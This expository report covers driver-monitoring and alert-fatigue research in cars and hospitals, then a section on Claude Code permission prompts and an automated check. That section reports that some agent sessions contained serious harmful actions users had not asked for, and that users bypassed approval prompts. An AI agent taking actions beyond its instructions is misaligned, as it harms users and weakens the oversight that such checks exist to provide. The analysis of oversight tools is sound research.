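Many systems check that a driver's hands are on the steering wheel by measuring torque, the twisting force the driver applies to it. If the car detects no torque for a while, it starts a series of alerts. In the hands-on mode of Ford's BlueCruise, the first alert appears after 15 seconds. Torque doesn't show where the driver is looking, and it is a crude test even for hands. Before a fatal Tesla crash in Williston, Florida, in 2016, Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes and had detected torque for a total of 25 seconds, according to the NTSB.

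Torque sensing also causes false alarms, because a hand can rest on the wheel without turning it. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, analysed video of people using Autopilot. In 52% of the first-stage reminders where the video showed the driver's hands, at least one hand was already on the wheel, so the reminder had a positive predictive value of about 48% as an alert for missing hands. Drivers could also stop the alerts without using their hands, and in 126 cases they nudged the wheel with a knee or another body part.

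A camera gives more direct evidence. In the Ford Mustang Mach-E, it sits on top of the steering column and faces the driver. The software uses the position of the driver's head and eyes to assign each look to a zone, such as the windshield, the central screen or the footwell. Only looks at the windshield count as attention to the road. But the software estimates only the direction of the driver's gaze, and the driver may be looking at something other than the road in that direction.

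After the Philadelphia crash, NTSB investigators tested the driver-monitoring system in another Mach-E. They reproduced the driver's seating position and had a man hold a phone at the top of the steering wheel, first sideways and then upright. Both times he looked at the phone, the system recorded that he was looking through the windshield. When he looked at the top of the wheel without the phone there, it correctly recorded that he was looking at the instruments. The camera does not capture the space between the wheel and the windshield, so the system cannot detect a phone blocking the driver's view.

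This test used one car and one driver, but the fault comes from the camera's position, so it would probably affect other drivers too. The Philadelphia driver could therefore have used her phone without getting an alert, although the test doesn't prove that she did. Ford's camera system is also not designed to detect drowsiness or impairment, so it could classify a drunk driver who faced forwards as attentive.

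Even a perfect gaze tracker would miss some drivers who are failing to supervise the car. The NTSB cites Victor and colleagues (2018), who found that drivers can have their eyes on a hazard and their hands on the wheel and still not act, because they expect the car to respond.

### How a short glance restarts the timer

Ford's system alerts drivers who look away from the road for five continuous seconds. The timer resets whenever the system detects a look at the road lasting at least 0.2 seconds. The following hypothetical timeline shows what that rule allows.

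| Time | Driver looks at | Timer at the end | Total time looking away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4.8 seconds | Central screen | 4.8 seconds | 4.8 seconds |
| 4.8 to 5 seconds | Road | 0 | 4.8 seconds |
| 5 to 9.8 seconds | Central screen | 4.8 seconds | 9.6 seconds |
| 9.8 to 10 seconds | Road | 0 | 9.6 seconds |
| Same pattern up to 60 seconds | Mostly the screen | Never reaches 5 seconds | 57.6 seconds |

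At 75 mph, the car would travel a mile and a quarter in that minute while the driver watched the road for 2.4 seconds. The driver could continue like this indefinitely without triggering an alert.

The driver in the San Antonio crash alternated in a similar way. His last three looks at the screen lasted 1.4, 1.6 and 1 seconds. Each was under the two-second maximum that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, recommends for glances at devices in the car. He would not have broken a rule that applies to each glance separately in those five seconds.

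The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), which rates the safety of new cars, uses a stricter test. To get its top ratings, a car must alert a driver who looks away for more than three seconds, or for a total of 10 seconds within 30 seconds. The count restarts only after the driver looks at the road for two seconds.

Under these rules, the driver in the illustration would get an alert during the first look at the screen. A driver could still learn to avoid alerts by repeatedly looking away for 2.9 seconds and then at the road for two, which would mean looking away 59% of the time. If the count never restarted, the limit of 10 seconds in 30 would keep that share to about a third.

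It is unclear how much Euro NCAP's rules would have helped in San Antonio. Under the three-second limit, the driver's last alert would have come at least two seconds earlier. The 10-second limit might have triggered another alert, depending partly on whether he looked at the road for two full seconds after that one. Nobody knows whether he did, because the car's detailed gaze record covers only the last five seconds.

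### How attention changes over weeks of use

In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) from IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) studied how drivers' behaviour changes as they get used to partial automation. Twenty-nine people in the Boston area each drove a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks. Its partial automation system, Pilot Assist, requires hands on the wheel. The researchers used video of highway driving to measure how often people did something else with their hands or eyes, such as eating, grooming, holding a phone or using the car's controls.

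Volvo dealers updated the cars' software twice during the research, so the researchers divided the participants into three groups. Group A drove before the updates. Group B drove after the first one, which made the automated steering cut out less often. Group C drove after the second, which gave the reminders escalating colours and sounds. The table shows the share of driving time each group spent on these other activities.

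| Group | Driving manually, weeks 1–2 | Driving manually, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% |

Groups A and B were at first less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it. Group C spent about a third of its time with Pilot Assist on other activities throughout the month. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) says that all three groups were distracted more often when using the system, but this was true of groups A and B only in the second half of the month.

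The percentages are weaker evidence of a change over time than they appear, because they are based on little driving. In the second half, group A used Pilot Assist for about an hour in total and group B for 0.6 hours, so group B's 24.7% represents about nine minutes of activity. Only group B's increase was statistically significant. Drivers also chose when to turn Pilot Assist on, and some may have done so because they wanted to eat or pick up a phone. If so, the automation didn't cause all of the extra distraction, although it may have made people more willing to do these things while driving.

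Group C had the most insistent reminders and was the most distracted, but this doesn't show that the reminders failed. Its members drove more than twice as many highway hours as either of the other groups. The researchers had also changed how they recruited participants, and group C's training emphasised the benefits of the automation, while the earlier training had emphasised its limits.

A longer trial found a similar decline. In *A multi-method approach to understanding drivers' experiences and behavior*, people new to partial automation at first paid more attention to their surroundings with the system on than when driving manually. After six to eight weeks, their attention with the system on had fallen significantly on the simpler of the highways tested. But recordings of their brain activity showed no sign that automation had reduced their workload or engagement.

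### Whether reminders restore attention

Mueller and colleagues studied how reminders affected 14 people who had never driven with partial automation. Each had a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month, and together they drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on. At the time, Autopilot monitored drivers only by the torque they applied to the steering wheel and their use of certain controls. The alerts began with a silent message and a flashing blue light on the central display. If the driver didn't respond in time, usually within about 15 seconds, the car added tones, and eventually it slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

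The drivers received 3,858 alerts, or one every 3.2 miles, and 98% of these ended at the first stage. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of first-stage alerts rose from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, while that of escalated alerts fell from 4.2 to 1.5. Drivers evidently learned to stop the alerts before they became unpleasant.

Drivers also did less between alerts to prevent new ones. Around first-stage alerts, the share of time with no hands on the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in the fourth week than in the first. The share of time spent looking away from both the road and the display rose by 9 points, as did the share spent on activities unrelated to driving. Drivers who took their hands off the wheel after an alert did so about a second sooner than in the first week. IIHS president David Harkey said drivers had in effect learned from the system that "paying attention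 means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds".

The clearest evidence about attention comes from comparing the 10 seconds before a first-stage alert with the 10 seconds after it. The alert got drivers to put their hands back on the wheel, which is what its sensor measured, and the share of time with no hands on the wheel fell from 48% to 35%. Drivers did not look at the road more after the alert (74% of the time) than before it (77%). During the alert, they looked at the road only 56% of the time because they were looking at the message on the central display.

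The study can't show whether drivers became less attentive overall, because the researchers coded behaviour only around alerts, when a driver is more likely to be distracted. They also couldn't code where drivers were looking in about a third of the first-stage alerts, for example because it was dark or the driver wore sunglasses. Every driver got reminders, so nobody knows how distracted the drivers would have become without them.

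Learning when reminders come may still make drivers somewhat safer, because they moved from a few long lapses towards more frequent, shorter ones, and longer lapses generally carry a higher risk of a crash. Reminders may work best as a limit on how long a lapse can last, even if they don't make people want to watch the road. But a torque-based reminder only limits how long drivers go without nudging the wheel, so limiting how long they look away requires tracking their gaze, with a timer that a 0.2-second glance can't restart.

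### Slowing the car and locking drivers out

When a driver keeps ignoring alerts, some cars intervene automatically. Ford's system adds a continuous sound and a vibration or similar physical signal, then brakes. It slows the car to about 6 mph if there is no vehicle ahead and the lane lines are visible, or to a stop if they aren't. Braking reduces the severity of a collision and is hard for the driver to ignore, but a car stopping on a fast road is a hazard to other traffic.

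A lockout penalizes drivers who ignore the alerts by taking away the system. Mueller and colleagues recorded 16 lockouts, nine of them in the first week and only one in the fourth. The decline is consistent with lockouts deterring drivers, but it mostly reflects a change in one driver, who had 12 of the 16. Ten drivers in the study never had a lockout.

Three of the four drivers with lockouts tried to turn Autopilot back on during the same trip, in some cases two seconds later. They may not have understood the message, or may have hoped it was mistaken. A lockout that ends with the trip also does little about a driver who gets locked out again on the next one. Counting lockouts across trips would target drivers with repeated lockouts without affecting most others.

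Owners may be willing to accept lockouts. In a survey described in Fleet Management Weekly's *IIHS many people treat partially automated vehicles as self driking* (2022), a slim majority of the Autopilot and Super Cruise (General Motors' system) owners who had experienced a lockout found it irritating. But after hearing the purpose of lockouts, most respondents agreed that lockouts would make them feel safer.

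Tesla made changes of this kind in December 2023, when it recalled about two million cars in the United States because Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. A software update made the visual alerts more prominent, added checks on the driver, and could suspend people from using the steering feature if they repeatedly failed to show they were paying attention. In April 2024, NHTSA opened a review of whether the remedy was adequate, citing crashes in cars that already had the update. It also noted that part of the remedy required owners to opt in and that drivers could easily reverse it. The cars in the IIHS and MIT study ran software from 2021 and 2022, so its results can't show whether the recall worked.

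### Standards and recommendations

Since 2024, the European Union has required new car models to have systems that track the driver's gaze and warn about distraction, and since July 2026 it has required them in all new cars. Euro NCAP's criteria go further and address the phone problem found in the Ford test. To meet them, a car must detect a driver holding a phone at the top of the steering wheel, just below the view through the windshield.

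In the United States, IIHS has rated safeguards for partial automation since 2024. Its tests check how accurately a car tracks the driver's eyes and head and whether it detects a phone-shaped object in the driver's hand. They also check whether someone can get around the hands-on requirement, for example by attaching a weight to the wheel. Consumer Reports, a product-testing organisation, publishes its own ratings, and the two have reached different conclusions about some vehicles. Carmakers don't have to meet either set of criteria.

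In 2020, the NTSB asked NHTSA to develop performance standards for driver monitoring with SAE International, and then to require them. SAE never responded to the board's parallel request. In 2025, NHTSA told the board that it had enough expertise to develop standards alone. It presented early research results that November but had not issued a standard by the time of the board's 2026 report.

That report replaced the request with a more specific one. The board wants NHTSA to require that every new car with partial automation can:

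- warn drivers about short glances away that add up over a longer period;
- distinguish a look at the road from a look at something in front of it, such as a phone;
- time its alerts to minimise how long drivers look away.

It made the same three requests to Ford, and also asked the company to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use and to set more appropriate limits on speeding. The board sent the recommendations on 14 April and asked for replies within 90 days (NTSB, 2026). It cannot enforce them, and those to Ford cover only new vehicles, so they would not fix the monitoring in cars already on the road.

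The board also asked the US Department of Transportation to issue guidelines on designing automation that keeps drivers involved. One way is to let the driver and the car share the steering. In research the NTSB cites, cars with shared steering kept to the middle of the lane less precisely, but drivers stayed more engaged, partly because they could feel that the steering was imperfect. Shared steering isn't possible in a hands-free system, where the driver's only task is to watch.

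## Alert fatigue: what frequent warnings do to the response

Tesla drivers who got a reminder every 3.2 miles learned to silence it by nudging the wheel. Hospital staff get warnings far more often. *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer from the US government patient-safety site PSNet, cites a 2014 study in which the monitors on 66 intensive-care beds produced more than two million alerts in a month. The primer puts this at 187 warnings per patient per day. Two million alerts would be about 1,000 per bed per day, so the lower figure presumably counts only some of them, such as those that made a sound.

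Alert fatigue is a lasting decline in appropriate responses to alerts, caused by exposure to many of them. It is dangerous because people may stop responding to the few alerts that matter. PSNet describes a hospitalized teenager who received a 38-fold overdose of an antibiotic, in large part because colleagues had advised the ordering doctor to "just ignore the alerts".

### Why people ignore alerts

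People may ignore alerts because too many arrive at once. A doctor with ten minutes for a patient and six warnings on the screen can't think about all of them, even if every one is correct. If overload is the problem, the doctor should respond better as soon as there are fewer warnings or more time.

People also respond more slowly or less strongly to alerts after earlier ones turned out to be false, which is called the cry-wolf effect. It can happen with one alert a week if that alert is nearly always wrong. People need to see the alert be right more often, and giving them more time won't fix the problem.

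Habituation is the weakening of a response to a repeated signal, whether or not the signal is false. People who live beside a railway stop noticing the trains, although every train is real. People may also stop noticing a warning that always looks the same, and a new colour or sound might restore their response for a while.

Real systems usually combine all three causes, because when a system raises many alerts, they tend to be mostly false and to look alike. The distinction still matters, because redesigning a hospital's warnings to look fresh will achieve little if doctors ignore them for being wrong.

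### One true alert in seven

As with the head scans, a low base rate can make most alerts false even when a program is fairly accurate. Suppose a program with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity checks 10,000 prescriptions, 1% of which contain a dangerous error. It flags 80 of the 100 dangerous prescriptions and 495 safe ones, so about one in seven of its 575 alerts is true.

The table shows what happens to that share when one feature of the example changes.

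| Version of the program | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| Sensitivity raised to 100% | 100 | 495 | 17% |
| Specificity raised to 99% | 80 | 99 | 45% |
| Same program, but only 0.1% of prescriptions are dangerous | 8 | 500 | 1.6% |

Almost all prescriptions are safe, and false alerts come from the safe ones, so catching every dangerous prescription hardly changes what doctors experience. Raising specificity from 95% to 99% removes 80% of the false alerts.

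If one alert in seven is true, the chance that ten in a row are all false is about one in five. Many doctors would see such a run and could easily conclude that the program is useless. But if checking an alert takes one minute, they would spend about seven minutes for each dangerous prescription they find. That is worthwhile if the error could kill someone, so a low share of true alerts doesn't by itself justify ignoring them.

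People may check some alerts and ignore the rest. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, mention probability matching, in which people respond to alerts about as often as the alerts are true. Doctors who acted on one alert in seven at random would catch about 11 of the 80 flagged errors and let 69 through, which would do more harm than the 20 errors the program misses.

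### What false alarms do to trust in silence

An alarm also gives information when it is silent. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), Meyer distinguishes *compliance*, which means acting when the alarm goes off, from *reliance*, which means taking no precautions when it doesn't. His example is a cockpit light that warns of carburettor ice. A pilot who deals with the ice when the light comes on is complying, and one who never checks for ice while the light is off is relying.

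Compliance should depend on the share of alerts that are true, and reliance on how often the program is right when it gives no alert. In the prescription example, only 14% of alerts are true, but the program is right in 9,405 of the 9,425 cases (99.8%) where it gives no alert. A doctor could sensibly be wary of the alerts and still trust the program when it gives none.

People don't fully separate compliance from reliance. In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) had 32 students track a moving target with a joystick while watching a hard-to-read gauge. Some students had no alarm, and the others had one meant to sound when the gauge went out of range. For one group the alarm was perfect. For another it gave 32 false alarms over 80 trials but never missed a failure, and for a third it missed 32 of the 40 failures but never gave a false alarm. The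 researchers told the students which kind of error to expect.

Students with the false alarms tracked the target worse than those with the perfect alarm, even while the alarm was silent. They were apparently checking the gauge themselves, although this alarm never missed a failure. They also detected failures less accurately than students with no alarm. The alarm that missed failures seemed to affect only reliance. The experiment shows that false alarms can damage both responses, but it doesn't show how much they would do so at work, because each group had only eight students and the imperfect alarms were wrong on 40% of trials.

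The students who received false alarms still responded to 93% of the true ones, so they were still paying attention. They also wrongly confirmed 35% of the false ones. People who have to answer a doubtful alarm under pressure can make commission errors, such as confirming a false alarm, as well as miss warnings.

That alarm never missed a real event, so the result might not hold for ordinary systems that both miss events and give false alarms. *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) tested this with 60 students, who saw a red or green cue and then looked for the digit 3 in a blurred image. The experiment varied how often each colour was right. When green cues were right 90% of the time, students relied on them if 95% of red cues were also right, but showed no sign of doing so if only 75% were. How often green cues were right had no detectable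 effect on how students responded to red ones.

Losing reliance can help if it makes people look at the evidence themselves, but it didn't help these students. They would have done better by always following the cues, and so would many of the radiologists and judges who overrode correct predictions. Hospital staff rarely have time to check every patient for whom no alarm has sounded. Records of ignored alerts also measure only compliance, because nobody has to click anything when the system is silent.

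### How often doctors override drug alerts

The largest body of evidence on ignored alerts concerns software that warns doctors about prescriptions. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of warnings that two drugs may be dangerous together. On average, clinicians overrode 79.8% of these alerts (95% confidence interval 73.0 to 86.7%). The review is a preprint and has not yet been peer reviewed, but overriding was common across the individual studies, with rates from 55.4% to 95.7%.

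Studies agree much less on how many overrides were mistakes. The share of overrides that reviewers judged inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. This variation must come partly from differences between the alerts and partly from reviewers using different criteria.

Clinicians are often right to override alerts. In a study of more than 150,000 drug-allergy warnings, Slight, Beeler and Seger (2016) found that clinicians overrode 81% of them for hospital patients and 77% for outpatients. Independent reviewers judged more than 96% of the overrides appropriate, so the fault was mostly in the alerts. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers 24,849 drug-interaction alerts in primary care, where the clinics had already screened out unimportant ones. Clinicians accepted 40% of the alerts. Reviewers examined 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode most often, a sample that may not be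 typical, and judged only 68% appropriate. Some of the inappropriate overrides put patients at risk of dangerously low blood pressure or heart damage.

### Why an override rate doesn't measure fatigue

Researchers often treat a high override rate as a sign of alert fatigue. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews of alerts to doctors and found only one that stated how to measure fatigue. That review used the number of alerts, which measures the suspected cause of fatigue but not how doctors respond. Ten reviews reported override rates, and only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate.

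In an outpatient study that Ray and colleagues cite, more than two million medication orders produced 157,483 alerts, and clinicians overrode 52.6% of them. Reviewers checked 600 of the overrides against patients' charts and judged about 53% appropriate. If the sample was representative, clinicians wrongly overrode about a quarter of all alerts.

In that study, clinicians overrode 77.4% of the warnings about a patient's allergies and 78.0% of the renal alerts, which warn that a drug or dose may not suit someone with weak kidneys. But reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate and only 12% of the renal ones. Per 100 alerts, that comes to about six inappropriate overrides for allergy warnings and 69 for renal alerts, a difference that the override rates don't show. Nanji, Seger and Slight (2018), in *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients*,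 also found that most overrides of renal alerts were inappropriate.

Even the wrong overrides may have causes other than fatigue. Ray and colleagues argue that fatigued people would override every type of alert at a similar rate because they would no longer distinguish between them. In the outpatient study, the four types that clinicians overrode most had rates of 77% to 85%, so other types must have had rates well below the average of 52.6%. The clinicians were evidently still distinguishing between alerts. They may have ignored the renal ones because they underestimated the danger or because the screen didn't make it clear. If so, explaining the danger better would help more than reducing the number of alerts, which could remove warnings that patients needed.

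Acceptance figures can overstate how often physicians follow alerts. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* found that many physicians who accepted an alert later ordered the same drug again, and it counted those cases as overrides if the new order came within 48 hours. A system that logged only the first click would have recorded those alerts as successes.

It also isn't enough to ask people whether they feel tired of alerts, because those who ignore alerts completely may not feel tired of them. A clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said that staff didn't rely on their system's alerts, "so there's no fatigue involved there".

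Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a significant and sustained fall in appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after ruling out other causes such as a busier season. Suppose doctors respond appropriately to 90% of alerts when a system is new and 70% a year later. If other causes were ruled out, the estimate of fatigue would be 20 percentage points. A ward that had been at 70% from the start would also have a problem, but it would not count as fatigue under this measure.

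The proposal is sensible but hard to carry out. Somebody has to judge each response against the patient's record, which takes far longer than counting clicks. Many hospitals have also had alerts for years, so a baseline taken now would already include the effects of alert fatigue. Ray and colleagues describe the measure as hypothetical until someone tests it.

### Which cause the clinic data support

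Ancker and colleagues tried to separate the causes using the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York from 2010 to mid-2013. The records included about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted about 19% of the reminders. Overall, clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts, so that rate had little room to fall.

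Clinicians who got more reminders per visit accepted a smaller share of them, with a 30% relative fall in acceptance for each additional reminder, for example from 20% to 14%. But the number of reminders they acted on would hardly change. The typical clinician got 3.2 reminders per visit. Accepting 20% of 3.2 means acting on 0.64 reminders, and accepting 14% of 4.2 means acting on 0.59. Rather than giving up, clinicians may have had time for about the same amount of extra work at each visit, however many reminders appeared.

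The number of patients and visits per year had no detectable effect on overrides, so general workload didn't explain them. Ancker and colleagues report that an earlier chart review of warnings about warfarin, a blood thinner, linked inappropriate overrides to only one factor, the number of less important alerts that arrived at the same time. Both findings are correlations, and patients who trigger many alerts also tend to be more complicated to treat.

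About a quarter of the reminders and a third of the drug alerts repeated one that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. The researchers used these repeats as a stand-in for uninformative alerts because they couldn't check over a million alerts by hand. Each rise of five percentage points in the share of repeats was also associated with a 10% relative fall in acceptance of reminders. When clinicians had overridden a reminder the first time, they overrode 88% of the later ones for that patient, compared with 52% when they had accepted the first. Some of these overrides are sensible, because a doctor who has decided that a patient doesn't need a test has no reason to decide differently when the same message appears again.

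The study found little sign of habituation, which should make acceptance of a new reminder start high and then decline. Only one of six new reminders followed that pattern. It was for flu vaccination, and patients who came later in the season had probably already been vaccinated elsewhere. But six reminders is a small sample, and these clinicians had already seen thousands in the same format, so they could have been habituated to it before the new ones appeared. Ancker and colleagues also cite a trial of alerts prompting doctors to recruit patients for research, in which the response rate fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

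The clinic data therefore support crowding and uninformative alerts more strongly than habituation as explanations for alert fatigue. They also suggest a modest remedy, which is to stop repeating the same alert to a clinician about the same patient.

### Removing alerts, and what goes missing

Hospitals have tried several ways of reducing alerts. They can use laboratory results to limit kidney warnings to high-risk patients, drop categories of alert that rarely matter, or interrupt the doctor only for severe dangers. PSNet reports that primary care clinicians in the US Veterans Affairs system had been getting more than 100 alerts a day before a programme combined such changes with training and achieved "a small but meaningful reduction".

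If the override rate falls after a hospital removes irrelevant alerts, that is weak evidence that staff have started paying attention again. Ancker and colleagues describe a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after it removed irrelevant drug-interaction alerts. Before the change, pharmacists accepted 70 of every 1,000 alerts. If the hospital had removed 500 of the 930 they overrode, they would have accepted 70 of the remaining 500, which is an override rate of exactly 86%. The whole improvement could have come from removing alerts that pharmacists were already ignoring, with no change in how they treated the rest. That would still save time, but it wouldn't mean the pharmacists had recovered from alert fatigue.

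Filtering also removes some true alerts. Suppose a stricter version of the prescription program flags 60 of the 100 dangerous errors instead of 80, and 99 safe prescriptions instead of 495. The doctors now get 159 alerts instead of 575, and 38% are true. If they used to act on half of the true alerts, they caught 40 errors. To catch more than that with the stricter program, they have to act on more than two-thirds of the true alerts. In general, a filter prevents more harm only if the response rate to true alerts rises by a larger factor than the number of true alerts falls.

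Machine learning offers a faster way to find alerts to cut. Siru Liu and colleagues at Vanderbilt University Medical Center trained a model on two years of staff responses to predict when someone would dismiss an alert, then turned its predictions into readable rules. One rule was that staff are less likely to accept a reminder about breast cancer screening for a patient in a hospice. Of the 1,727 suggestions, 76 matched changes that the hospital later made by hand, and interviews with clinicians supported another 20. Those 96 changes would have removed 9.3% of nearly three million alerts.

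The researchers made this calculation on past data and left the effects on patients to a later study. Because the method learns from dismissals, it can suggest removing alerts that people should have heeded. In the outpatient study, a model trained on dismissals would have rated allergy and renal alerts about equally suitable for removal, although doctors were usually right to override the allergy alerts and wrong to override the renal ones. Human review of the suggested rules guards against this if reviewers check what happened to patients as well as which alerts their colleagues dismissed. The Vanderbilt model also found alerts that staff dismissed because of other problems, such as staffing, and deleting those alerts would hide the problems.

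Very few studies have measured what gets missed. Only five of the 44 studies in O'Sullivan and colleagues' review assessed clinical outcomes. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, describes severity tiers and machine-learning filters as feasible in single-site studies. A hospital could learn more by running a retired alert for some months without showing it to clinicians, then checking what happened to the patients it would have flagged.

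Fear of liability slows efforts to reduce alerts. PSNet cites a 2016 commentary which found that developers were reluctant to remove alerts in case a patient was harmed without a warning. An investigator can trace such a harm to the decision to remove the alert, while the harm from one more useless alert is spread over thousands of doctors and is much harder to trace.

When an organisation doesn't reduce the number of alerts, staff may do so themselves. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of devices that patients wear in hospital, found mainly negative effects in 30 of 48 studies that looked at alerts. In some cases, staff deliberately switched alarms off, which removes the true alerts along with the false ones.

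### Permission prompts for a coding agent

Programmers who work with AI agents get a similar stream of interruptions. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, can edit files and run commands on a user's computer. In manual mode, it asks for permission before it runs a command. Most of these prompts, like most drug alerts, concern something harmless, but they differ in that the agent waits for an answer.

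In August 2026 Anthropic began replacing Claude Code's permission prompts, for most individual and team subscribers, with an automated check that blocks risky commands and lets the others run. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a study comparing the check with human reviewers. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were taking part in a coding evaluation but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no real effect.

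Only 143 of the testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of the time when the dangerous prompt came early in a session, and about 5% of the time when it came after 50 or more earlier prompts. The automated check's block rate stayed flat.

The fall from 17% to 5% looks like alert fatigue, but it compares different people, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. The same fall would appear if the testers who got through 50 prompts were quicker and less careful from the start. Anthropic doesn't report how the vendor chose when each tester would see the dangerous command, or how many testers were in the early and late groups. Overload, false alarms and habituation could also each explain the decline, since a tester at the fiftieth prompt had seen a long run of similar requests, presumably all safe.

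The early figure is perhaps more important, because about 83% of testers approved a dangerous command before a long session could have worn them down. Some may have brought the habit of approving from their ordinary work. Others may not have recognised the danger, or may not have cared what happened in a test environment that wasn't theirs. Shorter sessions would do little about any of these causes. A developer whose own files were at stake might read more carefully, but might also be more used to clicking "yes".

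In Anthropic's figures from real use, users approve 97% of permission prompts, which is consistent with habitual approval but can't establish it. Like an override rate, the approval rate doesn't show whether users reject the right prompts. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who rejects 3% of prompts could be stopping every dangerous command or none of them. Users reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes before starting work, so they don't approve everything. But the gap between 39% and 3% doesn't measure lost attention, because people reject plans for many reasons, such as disliking the approach, and a plan is easier to have an opinion about than a single line of code.

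Many users had already found ways around the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. Nearly half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules allowing some commands to run without a prompt, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Like the nurses who disabled alarms, these users had turned off warnings about rare dangerous requests along with the routine ones.

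Anthropic has an interest in the result. It sells the agent, published the study in its announcement of the new default, and says the new mode lets the agent work longer without interruption. It also built the automated check to block destructive and irreversible actions, so a test made up of clearly dangerous commands favors it. The comparison leaves out false alarms. A check that blocked every command would score 100%, and Anthropic gives no figure for how often its own check, or the testers, stopped a safe one. At Gusto, a company that uses the new mode, about 10% of sessions included a block, but nobody has reported how many of those blocks were correct.

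Even so, the difference is too large for most of these objections to explain. Sampling error on the human figure is only about two percentage points either way. The testers would have to be more than six times as vigilant in their own work as they were in the test to match the automated check on these commands. Anthropic's comparison of real sessions also favors the automated check, but it is weaker evidence because users had mostly chosen their own mode and another model did the grading. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check.

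The study also gives a rare count of how much human and machine errors overlapped. The testers were less likely to stop the dangerous commands that the automated check missed. They stopped 6 of the 116 it let through (5%), compared with 137 of the 937 it blocked (15%). Requiring these testers' approval for every command the check allowed would therefore have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

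Without the prompts, a user has to rely, in Meyer's sense, on the agent's silence. That silence would have been wrong for about one in nine of the study's planted commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. These reviews would be rarer than the old prompts, and people would choose to start them, but the study didn't test whether people do better under those conditions.

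## How strongly an interface should push

A hospital that wants doctors to heed its warnings can send fewer of them or make each one harder to ignore. Forcefulness is how strongly an interface demands attention or agreement. A design can demand a lot of attention but little agreement, or the reverse. For example, Claude Code's permission prompts demanded attention by stopping work, but testers could still approve a dangerous command with little effort.

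The table arranges common designs roughly from gentle to forceful, using a warning about two drugs that can cause bleeding when taken together.

| Design | What the doctor sees | Demand for attention | Demand for agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive display | A note on bleeding risk in a side panel | Very weak | Very weak |
| Flag | A coloured mark beside the order: "raises bleeding risk" | Moderate | Weak |
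| Recommendation | "Choose another antibiotic" | Moderate | Moderate |
| Pre-filled default | A form with another antibiotic already selected | Weak | Strong |
| Interrupting alert | A window that covers the form until the doctor closes it | Strong | Depends on the wording |
| Block | An order that will not go through | Strong | Very strong |

Defaults and interrupting alerts show why the two demands need to be separated. A doctor who is barely paying attention will accept a default, because it takes effect unless someone changes it, but will dismiss an interrupting alert, because closing the window is the quickest way to get on with the work. Blocks, such as Autopilot's lockouts, also exist outside hospitals.

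### Telling people what to do or telling them what was found

Wording alone can change how far people follow a machine's advice. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) gave 438 clinicians and 516 other people eight written summaries of calls to an imaginary crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency. Participants could send medical help or call the police, and were told to call the police only if they thought he might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether the summary described him as white or African-American, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

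One group decided without AI, and the other four saw output from a language model. For two of those four groups, the researchers had trained the model to favour calling the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. They worded the output as an instruction for some participants ("our model thinks you should call for police help") and as a flag for others ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence").

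Without AI, participants' choices did not differ significantly by race or religion. When the biased model gave instructions, clinicians' odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary did not mention. For non-experts, these ratios were 1.55 and 1.72. When the biased model only raised flags, none of these differences was significant.

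The next table shows how much the model's output influenced people. Each figure is the odds of calling the police when the model favoured it, divided by the odds when it did not.

| | Biased model, instruction | Biased model, flag | Unbiased model, instruction | Unbiased model, flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2.82 | 0.87 | 2.74 | 1.57 |
| Non-experts | 3.82 | 0.99 | 2.87 | 1.18 |

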